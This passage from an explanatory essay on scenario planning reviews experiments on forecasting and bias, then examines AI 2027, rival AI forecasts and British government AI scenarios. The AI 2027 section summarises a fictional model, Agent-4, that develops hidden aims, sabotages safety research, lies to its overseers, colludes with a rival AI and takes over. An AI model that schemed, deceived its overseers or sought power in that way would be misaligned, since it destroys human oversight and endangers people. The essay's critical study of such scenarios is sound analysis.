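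Other differences confound the comparison. Britain entered the pandemic with high rates of obesity and heart disease and with hospitals close to full. South Korea's only land border is closed and Taiwan is an island, but people cross freely between Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic. Hallett's account of the two Asian responses relies heavily on the witness statement of Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary during Alice and Cygnus, rather than on a systematic study of many countries. A fairer test would need a country that had escaped SARS and MERS but had built mass testing because of a scenario.

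## Experiments and studies of whether scenario planning works

Comparing Britain with South Korea cannot isolate the effect of a scenario, because the countries differed in too many other ways. Researchers can come closer by giving scenarios to some people and not others, or by questioning the same people before and after a workshop. They collect the answers before anyone knows what will happen, which avoids the hindsight that affects accounts of Shell's history. These experiments mostly show whether people find another future credible, and sometimes whether they choose differently, but they cannot show whether an organisation did better ten years later.

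Few experiments have tested whether scenario planning works. *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021) narrowed 3,758 search results to 16 publications, two of them case studies. Six of the 16 were quasi-experiments, which do not assign people to groups at random, and the management scholar Thomas Chermack co-wrote all six. Field studies ran for about two months on average, but laboratory sessions most often lasted a day or less, so many of the controlled experiments tested something much smaller than the exercises at Shell or the Coast Guard.

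### Do scenarios make people less sure?

Researchers often measure confidence by asking for a range. A manager who is 90% sure that next year's profit margin will fall between 8% and 12% is more confident than one whose 90% range is 4% to 16%. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so advocates of scenario planning hope it will widen them.

Two experiments from the 1990s reached contrary results on how scenarios affect forecasters' confidence. In Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), business students forecast things that mattered to them, such as a company's market share. They gave wider ranges after using a scenario, but the study had no comparison group without scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), who did have one, asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate for the next five decades. Students who had read scenarios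 were more confident than those who had not, according to the summary in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

The disagreement goes deeper when the number of scenarios comes into it. This is how Crawford reads the two sets of ranges:

| Experiment | After one scenario | After a high and a low scenario |
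|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | Wider | Narrower |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Narrower | Wider |

The most likely explanation is that the students had different tasks. Schoemaker's students had up to a week to write about their own problems, one to five years ahead, and often doubted the extreme outcomes he asked them to explain. Kuhn and Sniezek's students had less than 45 minutes to read short paragraphs about subjects they knew little about, and had no particular reason to doubt either extreme. If this is right, a pair of contrasting scenarios widens people's expectations only when they can believe both. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that this explanation is a guess.

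In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, students who read opposing scenarios gave wider forecast ranges than students who read none, yet rated themselves more confident. Crawford compared this experiment with two others that had a group without scenarios, and that group was the least confident in all three. In one of the other two, by Schnaars and Topol (1987), the scenarios raised people's confidence in their sales forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate.

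A wider range is an improvement only if it contains the true value more often. Nobody could check that for a fifty-year forecast of Chicago's murder rate, so these experiments show that scenarios change people's confidence but not whether the change is for the better.

### Framing and hunches

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, a board may accept a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject the same plan if it "loses 400 of 600". In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested whether scenario planning reduces this bias in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. The students did a full scenario exercise with a facilitator, part of one, an exercise with traditional strategy tools, or none of these. The full exercise reduced the bias, and its participants reported better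 decisions than those who used traditional tools. According to Crawford, the partial exercise may have been no better than doing nothing.

This is the most encouraging controlled result for scenario planners, and it gives them a reason not to cut the process short. The evidence on framing is stronger than the evidence on decision quality, because the students rated their own decisions and may have rated them generously after spending a day on an interesting exercise.

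Framing can also bias scenario teams. In Crawford's experiments, hundreds of volunteers worked through steps of scenario planning after reading about an organisation that faced either a high or a low threat. Small changes in this information produced several biases in their thinking. A facilitator who opens a workshop with an alarming slide may therefore partly determine its outcome.

Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, surveyed 170 people from ten American organisations before and after scenario projects. Afterwards, participants reported relying more on intuition, which the questionnaire associates with hunches and feelings, and less on logical comparison of alternatives. The researchers had expected this shift and regard it as useful in a fast-changing environment, but it is less welcome if vivid stories mislead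 people's hunches. The study is weak evidence that the workshops caused the shift, because the 44 people in it who had not taken part in scenario planning were volunteers, and the workshops used Chermack's own version of the method.

### Practitioners and their highways

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenario planning on practitioners rather than students, at three workshops held for American transport agencies. The agencies invited freight company executives, government planners and others who knew the region, and told them that their advice would inform real investment plans for the next 30 years.

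Before the workshop, each expert judged a list of investments, such as highways, rail lines and port expansions. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios. Each group spent the morning in its scenario, where every member used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and veto up to three as wasteful. In the afternoon, the groups explained their votes to one another and looked for investments that made sense in every scenario. The experts filled in the same questionnaire at the start, after the morning session and at the end.

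At a state transport department, experts changed 55% of their judgements by the end, either in the recommendation or in how sure they were of it. At an ocean port, experts changed 69%. Their average confidence hardly moved (at the port, it went from 81.1% to 81.4%) because some experts became surer and others less sure.

The experts tended to change their views in line with their scenario. When port experts revised their view of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the revisions were favourable. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% were unfavourable. Both figures would have been close to half if the scenario had had no influence. Because the experts were assigned to scenarios at random, this is good evidence that spending a few hours on one imagined future affects people's advice. It also shows the danger of stopping after one scenario, since the port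 would have received different advice if the experts had been assigned different ones.

Experts at the state department were less likely to change the judgements they had been most certain about, revising 36% of them compared with roughly 70% of the others. Those confident judgements are the ones scenario planning most needs to change if it is to loosen a consensus. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who already supports a project with complete certainty cannot become any more favourable.

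The third workshop, at a federal agency, gives the clearest sign that a workshop changed decisions. Its 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for that kind of infrastructure (the most flexible). The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. In the port town example, this would mean more councillors wanting to build half the school and keep the land.

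Several things besides the scenarios could explain the shift. The study had no control group, so a day's conversation with other experts might have had the same effect, and some people change their answers whenever they fill in a questionnaire twice. The questionnaire identified the more flexible options, which may have hinted at the desired answer. The researchers also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although only 27 people gave them, so their statistics overstate the certainty of the result. Flexibility also has a cost, and nobody yet knows whether the flexible investments would have served the region better.

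### When scenarios made forecasts worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested 68 business students on a task with a right answer. Each student saw graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand, and decided how to divide a factory's capacity of 750 units among them. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

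The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average. Those with scenarios missed it by 24 if the wording was mild and 23 if it was strong. A commercial forecasting program missed by 11. Students with scenarios also made worse production decisions. The group without scenarios could expect to sell 665 units, compared with 628 and 643 for the others. Even so, students who had received scenarios rated their usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5.

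People reading a graph tend to give too much weight to its last point. Product K had averaged about 122 units over the 20 weeks but dropped to 99 in the last one. Its worst-case scenario described a dispute with a supplier, and its best case described good reviews and a healthy economy. A student who had noticed the drop now had a reason for it, and apparently paid little attention to the good reviews. When a product's latest figure was high, the best case would have had the same effect. In the researchers' statistical model, a last point 10 units above average raised the forecast by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them.

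The experiment's design put scenarios at a disadvantage. Demand was random, so the supplier dispute was no help in predicting the following week, and anyone who took it seriously was bound to do worse. A real dispute would be worth knowing about. The scenarios also described good and bad cases for a single product, the kind of exercise Wack dismissed. They could still have made the students more realistic about how much demand varies, but they did not. In all three groups, nearly every student's stated confidence implied far too little variation.

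The finding matters beyond factories because a balanced set of scenarios could strengthen a consensus in the same way. A group that has just watched a run of rapid progress, or a run of disappointments, can pick the scenario that matches what it has just seen and disregard the others. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic cases to separate groups. The transport workshops and the Coast Guard divided people between scenarios in much this way, which at least ensures that someone works on the unfashionable one.

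### Probabilities that add up to 158%

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes scenario exercises he ran with some of the experts whose political forecasts he scored over two decades. He asked them to imagine different futures for Canada, which might have broken up if Quebec left, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to Econlib (2006).

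Someone who bets on such beliefs is certain to lose money. Suppose each possible outcome for Canada has a ticket that pays £1 if it happens, and an expert buys every ticket at the price he thinks it is worth. He spends £1.58 on the set and gets back £1, whichever outcome occurs.

The experts had also raised their probabilities for things that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate as well as less consistent. The effect was strongest among the specialists Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters, because their open-mindedness made them easier to sway with a good story. "Hedgehogs", who see the world through one big theory, avoided the effect by dismissing the odd possibilities.

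The port town shows how this can change a decision. Suppose the government has cancelled the rail line, which leaves only Yard Town and Quiet Town, and the councillors put the chance of the shipyard closing at 10%. Building half the school is cheaper on average only if that chance is above 13%, so they choose the large school. Then a facilitator asks how the yard might close, and the councillors think of four separate ways: a foreign rival wins the next big order (6%), the navy cancels a contract (5%), the owners sell the site for housing (4%), or the yard cannot recruit enough welders (3%). These add up to 18%, but the councillors still put the chance of the yard staying open at 90%, so their probabilities now total 108%.

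Scaling the probabilities down to total 100% still leaves the chance of closure at 18/108, or about 17%. That is above the threshold, so the council builds half, even though nothing has happened to the shipyard. If 10% was right, the new plan costs about £0.9 million more on average than the large school. But perhaps the councillors said 10% only because nobody had thought about welders, in which case 17% may be the better estimate. Unpacking a possibility can correct an oversight or create a false alarm, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

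Besides making a future easy to picture, a detailed story replaces one hard question with several easy ones. Suppose the yard loses an order, lays off its apprentices, loses its best engineers, misses a delivery and closes, and each step has a 70% chance given the steps before it. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, but a reader who finds each step plausible is likely to estimate something nearer 70%. Shell's planners used the same multiplication in the three miracles to challenge their managers' optimism, but storytellers usually leave it out.

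Tetlock wrote that when people concentrate on one story, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". But Crawford reports that imagining how events might have gone differently reduced hindsight bias in Tetlock's experts. When Tetlock later asked them to recall their old forecasts, they tended to remember them as closer to the truth than they were.

A later experiment suggests that a warning can limit the harm. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, each about 45 minutes long, before they forecast world events for the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Scenario training taught its volunteers to imagine more futures, but also to avoid overpredicting change and to keep their probabilities from adding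 up to more than 100%. Probability training taught the volunteers who received it to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence.

The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, then adding the squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Among volunteers who worked alone, forecasts made in a question's first week averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Over the whole first year, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat both. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year.

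Scenario training produced small gains, and in some periods it made no difference or slightly worsened results. But it did not cause the damage that Tetlock's earlier exercise had. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers' questions closed after about three months on average, while Tetlock's experts were thinking years ahead.

### Companies that plan with scenarios

Experiments end long before a strategy's results are known, so some researchers compare companies instead. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may simply be more likely to take up scenario planning. It takes money and senior managers' time, which struggling firms lack.

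Scenario planning could appear to raise returns even if it had no effect, because stronger firms may be more likely to use it. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 50 strong ones earn a 12% return and 50 weak ones earn 4%, whether or not they use scenario planning. If 30 of the strong firms and 10 of the weak ones use it, users earn 10% on average and non-users about 6.7%. A researcher who compared only those averages would wrongly credit scenario planning with the 3.3-point difference. Real users also differ from non-users. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios, and those with longer planning horizons used them more.

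In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum judged how well large firms' foresight work matched their needs in 2008, then looked at the same firms' results in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average. Profits in 2015 cannot have caused good foresight in 2008, but good managers might have produced both. Corporate foresight also includes much besides scenarios, such as tracking new technologies. Any firm that failed in between would have had no 2015 results to compare.

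Reviews of the wider literature describe the same shortage. The European Environment Agency collected 52 works that evaluate scenarios and still called for more research on a broader evidence base. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* reviews the field with the aim of making research more rigorous while keeping it useful to practitioners. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) argues for experiments in the field, with scenario planning as its example.

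The chapter *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* compares the problem to testing medical treatments and adapts 13 research methods from medicine. The analogy is good because doctors also have to separate a treatment's effect from the health of the patients who choose it. A large organisation could, for example, randomly choose which divisions hold a scenario exercise this year and which hold it next year, then compare their plans before the second group starts. This would measure changes in decisions at the scale where scenario planners work, but it would still take years to find out whether the changed plans were better.

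### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Planners who refuse to put probabilities on scenarios can cite Tetlock's work with experts. If describing a future makes people judge it more likely, the end of a workshop is a bad time to ask them for a probability. These planners also fear that probabilities will defeat the purpose of the exercise, because a finance officer who sees 60% beside one scenario will plan for that one. And a long story has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, so its probability means little until someone decides which parts count.

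Forecasters reply that people who decline to state a probability still act on one. A council that builds half the school to save money is acting as if the chance of Quiet Town is above 13%. If it writes the number down, others can challenge it and later score it. The fear about the finance officer is also weaker than it seems, since officials settle on the surprise-free scenario even without numbers, as the Dutch council found. A stated 15% chance of an empty school might do more to keep the council budgeting for Quiet Town than a story in an appendix.

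This depends on whether anyone can give useful probabilities for events decades away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, using estimates experts made in 1988 and 1997 of how likely countries were to change their borders or acquire nuclear weapons. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range. Long-range probabilities can therefore be useful on some subjects, but the researchers chose things that change slowly, so the results are weak evidence about subjects that change fast.

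One proposal is for rival schools of thought to agree in advance on questions they disagree about and on how far each answer should change their minds, then record who updates as agreed. This would test a planner's scenario against a forecaster's numerical prediction without first deciding whose method is better.

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Tetlock and Scoblic, who studied the Coast Guard, suggested dividing the work between scenario planners and forecasters. Planners write scenarios that identify important futures nobody would otherwise have asked about. They then turn each scenario into a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would show whether the world is moving towards it. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and these forecasts can be scored within months.

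For Quiet Town, the council might ask whether the yard will take on any apprentices this autumn. Suppose it puts the chance of closure at 10%, and thinks that a yard heading for closure would skip the intake 60% of the time, but a healthy one only 20%. If there is no intake, the chance of closure becomes (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20), or 25%, well above the 13% threshold. Unlike the councillors' rise from 10% to 17%, this increase is based on an event. With a trigger, the council also responds to an event, but learns only that it should act, not how much to change its beliefs.

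The proposal avoids making estimates at the moment when stories have most influence, and it gives forecasters questions of a kind they are known to answer well. It still requires judgement about the long run. The autumn intake will show whether the forecasters predicted apprentice numbers well, but the 60% and the 20%, which link those numbers to closure, cannot be scored from a single shipyard. The scenarios may also leave out what actually happens. If the yard stays open and robots do most of the work, the number of apprentices will fall and the council will wrongly conclude that Quiet Town is on its way.

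## AI 2027, a single detailed scenario

Tetlock and Scoblic wanted planners to write several scenarios and forecasters to put numbers on the questions those scenarios raise. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, does both, though most of the effort went into one story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, left OpenAI's governance team in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time on RAND's forecasting platform; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts in a livelier style. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on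 chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Along the way, it ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

### From stumbling agents to a 6–4 vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that can do AI research. In mid-2025 its AI agents are clumsy assistants that few people use. By early 2026 they speed up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. China pools its own AI research, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2.

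In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest, and the model has ended up with aims of its own. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, but the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo about the evidence to the press. The government sets up a joint committee to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

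The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the trust of officials and secretly allies with its Chinese counterpart under cover of a sham peace treaty. In mid-2030, an AI that the two systems built together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and check. Researchers cut off communication between copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, shut the system down and build models that reason in readable English. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, but it obeys a small committee of executives and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending, though they think slowing down was the better choice.

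### The forecasts under the story

The team kept the plot consistent by tracking one number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms supply about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, whose growth AI does not speed up in the story. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress is therefore about 5.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, the average of 10 and 1.

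The multiplier also sets the later dates. The team estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time to allow for help from AI. To use invented figures, people might need five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If the coder arrives in March 2027 and the multiplier then averages 12, the gap shrinks to five months and the researcher arrives in August, as in the story. With an average multiplier of 3, the researcher arrives in November 2028. Nobody had seen a multiplier of either size in April 2025, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

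The coder's predicted arrival date depended on a different trend. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. For coding tasks, the horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would be able to complete tasks that take people years.

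How soon AI can handle very long tasks depends heavily on whether each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. On this curve AI can handle tasks of any length in just over three years, however short its tasks are today. If every doubling takes four months instead, 40 months brings ten doublings, and an AI that starts with one-hour tasks ends with tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. The data available in 2025 were not enough to determine which curve was right.

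The team later conceded much of this. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, including strong disagreement about how far the trend bends upwards. They also said it was unclear what length of task an AI would have to manage before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. In December 2025 they had already replaced a curve on the original website after finding that it did not come from their model.

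### One path instead of several

Like a scenario, *AI 2027* is a connected story with causes and characters. Unlike the scenario sets at Shell or the Coast Guard, it had a stated goal of predictive accuracy and included figures that people could check. In an interview on an AI safety podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a future in detail produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when any one of them is unlikely.

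The two endings share every event up to October 2027. Comparing them would not help a ministry decide what to do if AI progress stalled, or if companies built powerful AI and nobody raced. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think-tank, consulted the *AI 2027* team informally and then built a more conventional set of five scenarios, *The future of AI*. They range from a new AI winter, in which progress and funding dry up, to an intelligence explosion, and CFG invites policymakers to test their plans against all of them.

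Kokotajlo's team knew the danger and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It still had to add a note to the website in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Two months later, it published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about its dates. Readers made a smaller mistake than the one Deirdre Hine feared over Britain's worst-case pandemic scenario, because AI 2027 was a prediction, but they still overlooked the range of dates around it.

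### Who read it, and what it did to their expectations

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary from 80,000 Hours, reports that millions of people read the scenario. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio recommended it on the scenario's website. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and in September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. Readers in China followed it too. In November 2026, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), reported that the team had moved its dates forward and that Kokotajlo felt "fear, sadness and anger".

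AI 2027 clearly put another future before decision-makers, which is the first of the four questions. There is little evidence of influence beyond that. People who read the scenario did not necessarily believe it, and no public record links a particular decision to it. Axios wrote in July 2026 that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety, but the fifteen months since the scenario came out had given the administration other reasons to do so.

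Whether AI 2027 challenged the consensus depends on the reader. It gave a concrete account of rapid change to officials and journalists who assumed that AI would change things gradually. The heads of the leading laboratories already expected AGI within five years, so for people in the industry it mostly added detail to a future they believed in. The scenario then became a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a post written with Kokotajlo's group, a survey of forecasts for 2025 helps to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". The group now reports real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace.

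This is a sensible way to score the scenario, but it treats every other future as a faster or slower version of the same story, much as Kahn and Wiener defined their eight variations by how far each departed from the standard world. It cannot represent a future in which AI becomes very capable but the United States and China never race.

### The rival account

In the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which became the best-known alternative. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and spreading those products through organisations, and argue that each step has its own limit on speed. A hospital cannot adopt a diagnostic system as fast as a laboratory can improve it, because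 someone has to test it on patients, retrain the staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. They expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work supervising AI. They favour policies that build resilience, the capacity to absorb many kinds of harm, and distrust measures that would keep powerful AI in a few hands.

Evidence since then partly supports each account. The leading AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, while the effect on overall employment and output has stayed small. But slow adoption does not contradict the plot of *AI 2027*, because its decisive events happen inside one company that uses its AI for its own research. The main disagreement is over whether that research faces limits on its speed like those that slow AI adoption in hospitals.

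Phoenix explains that METR's report on Anthropic combined many test results into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that. Someone who sided with Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI does best on tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, which most of these tests have but deciding which research is worth doing does not. The public version of the report also omits METR's specific evidence that extra computing power did not explain the speed-up, so outsiders cannot check that step.

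Other critics object to the scenario's level of detail. A long chain of plausible events is much less likely than it feels, and AI 2027 is an unusually long one. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this point, and their website marks the parts they are less confident about. Under a post announcing the scenario, one sceptical reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

### Scores and moving dates

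In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for the year before. Some of the results were:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion at the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion company by June | October |
| The leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

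Their overall figure, 65% of the predicted pace, depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75%. They chose the method that made their scenario look worse, which is somewhat reassuring in a self-assessment. They also acknowledged that some of the apparent hits were easy, since the passage on how companies train models to follow a written list of principles was already true when they published it.

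In the scenario, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July, so the larger of the two already had at least $50 billion.

The team's dates moved much more than its score:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 one of the likeliest years for a superhuman coder; Lifland's median 2030 |
| July 2025 | The model's median moves 1.5 years later |
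| February 2026 | Full automation of coding: Kokotajlo's median 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028; Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | An AI researcher better than the best humans, likely in 2027 |

The last change is bigger than it looks because the two forecasts are for different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. November's forecast gave an earlier date for the harder milestone of replacing the researchers.

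Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimates put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR's estimate of the overall speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. At 1.1, AI alone would have made progress less than 1.1 times as fast. In the scenario, OpenBrain had already passed that in early 2026, when 50% faster algorithmic progress made its overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. The claim that reality is ahead of the scenario therefore depends on METR's central estimate being about right, and on its guess of 80%.

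A government that had timed its preparations by the team's median forecast would have slowed them in 2025 and rushed them in November 2026. It would have done better to follow the list of things to watch that Lifland and Kokotajlo published in February, which includes revenue, time horizons and how much AI speeds up research. To use these as triggers, the government would also have had to decide in advance what to do when each one changed.

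### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, asks anyone who recommends a policy to test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At every step the writer has to ask what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in its own interests. If nobody can write such a story, something is wrong with the policy. Shell's planners did much the same with the three miracles.

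One of the group's examples is legal liability, the proposal that AI companies should pay for the harm their systems cause. In the autumn of 2027 as *AI 2027* describes it, OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is working against it, and a rival company is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of its AI, and if it stops, it loses its lead. A liability law would hardly change this decision, the one that matters most, because nobody outside the company has been hurt yet, and after an AI takeover there would be no court to sue in. The law may still have kept some dangerous products off the market earlier.

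The example also shows how much depends on the choice of story. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a plausible story in which liability works well. The group accepts this, but replies that people can then argue about which story is likelier, which is at least a clearer argument.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a plan is good. The port town's large school passes easily, because Yard Town is a plausible story in which it fills up, but it still has the worst outcome of any plan if Quiet Town arrives. The group calls the test a minimum standard and says anchoring on one scenario is perhaps its biggest risk, since people find a future more likely once they have written it out. It recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points, which is ordinary scenario planning.

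The best evidence that scrutiny can change a plan comes from the group's own work. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause, the group realised that the two countries would need technology to check each other's compliance, and that much of it did not exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to build that technology, and moved the subject up its list of real-world priorities.

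### Plan A

That story appeared in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it, under the title *Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, a deal lets the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while companies in several countries advance slowly and let outsiders inspect everything except the model weights. Even this slower path brings rapid change, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

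Readers quickly applied the group's own test. The team had put China's chance of winning through a secret project at under 10%, too low to make the attempt worthwhile. One reader on the AI Futures Project's site pointed out that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, because slowing the Americans would be a gain even if the secret project failed. If so, the story is not in equilibrium. Another thought that giving two governments constant oversight of the world's computing was as frightening as superintelligence. A third asked why a government that took superintelligence seriously would leave it in private hands. The team's 2025 scenario had included something close to a government takeover in its slowdown ending, where the president merges the leading companies under joint control.

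The same reader noticed that the plan needs political leaders to accept the danger by about 2028. By November the team expected AI to replace the best human researchers before then, so it changed its advice to have the companies pause first and the governments negotiate afterwards.

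## British government AI scenarios and RAND's AGI exercises

Most of the work behind *AI 2027* went into one story, but Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had already written five. It prepared them in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November, and replaced them with five new ones in June 2026. Both sets describe 2030, so readers can already check what they left out. RAND instead studied decisions, putting American officials and analysts into an imagined AI crisis in 2025 and recording what they wanted to do.

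### From 32 combinations to five stories

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the planners developed the first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts from universities, companies and government. They listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five: how capable it becomes, who can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They then gave each of the five two extreme outcomes for 2030. For access, either a few large companies keep the best systems to themselves, or they lose their dominance to start-ups and open source developers. The outcomes can be combined in 32 ways.

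To narrow down the 32 combinations, the planners checked all 40 pairs of outcomes for any that could not plausibly occur together. For example, if the experts decided that people would never use unsafe AI heavily, they would eliminate the eight combinations with both high use and low safety, one for each way the other three uncertainties could turn out. After this check, 13 combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

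The check is reasonable, because people learn little from a scenario that contradicts itself. But it also removes whatever the experts find implausible, so their shared beliefs shape the scenarios from early on. Voting for variety helps correct this, but only among the combinations that survived the check.

The planners scored the final five from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Safety | Open access | Cooperation | Use |
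|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The five scenarios first appeared publicly in October 2023, in short versions in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*. The full report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science did not release it until April 2025. GO-Science replaced the scenarios less than 14 months later.

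### What the first set caught and missed

GO-Science said that the scenarios were not predictions and that the real future would mix them, so it is fair to ask whether the scenarios together covered what happened, but not to mark them down for every detail. The planners made this easier to check by listing turning points in 2025 that could lead to particular scenarios.

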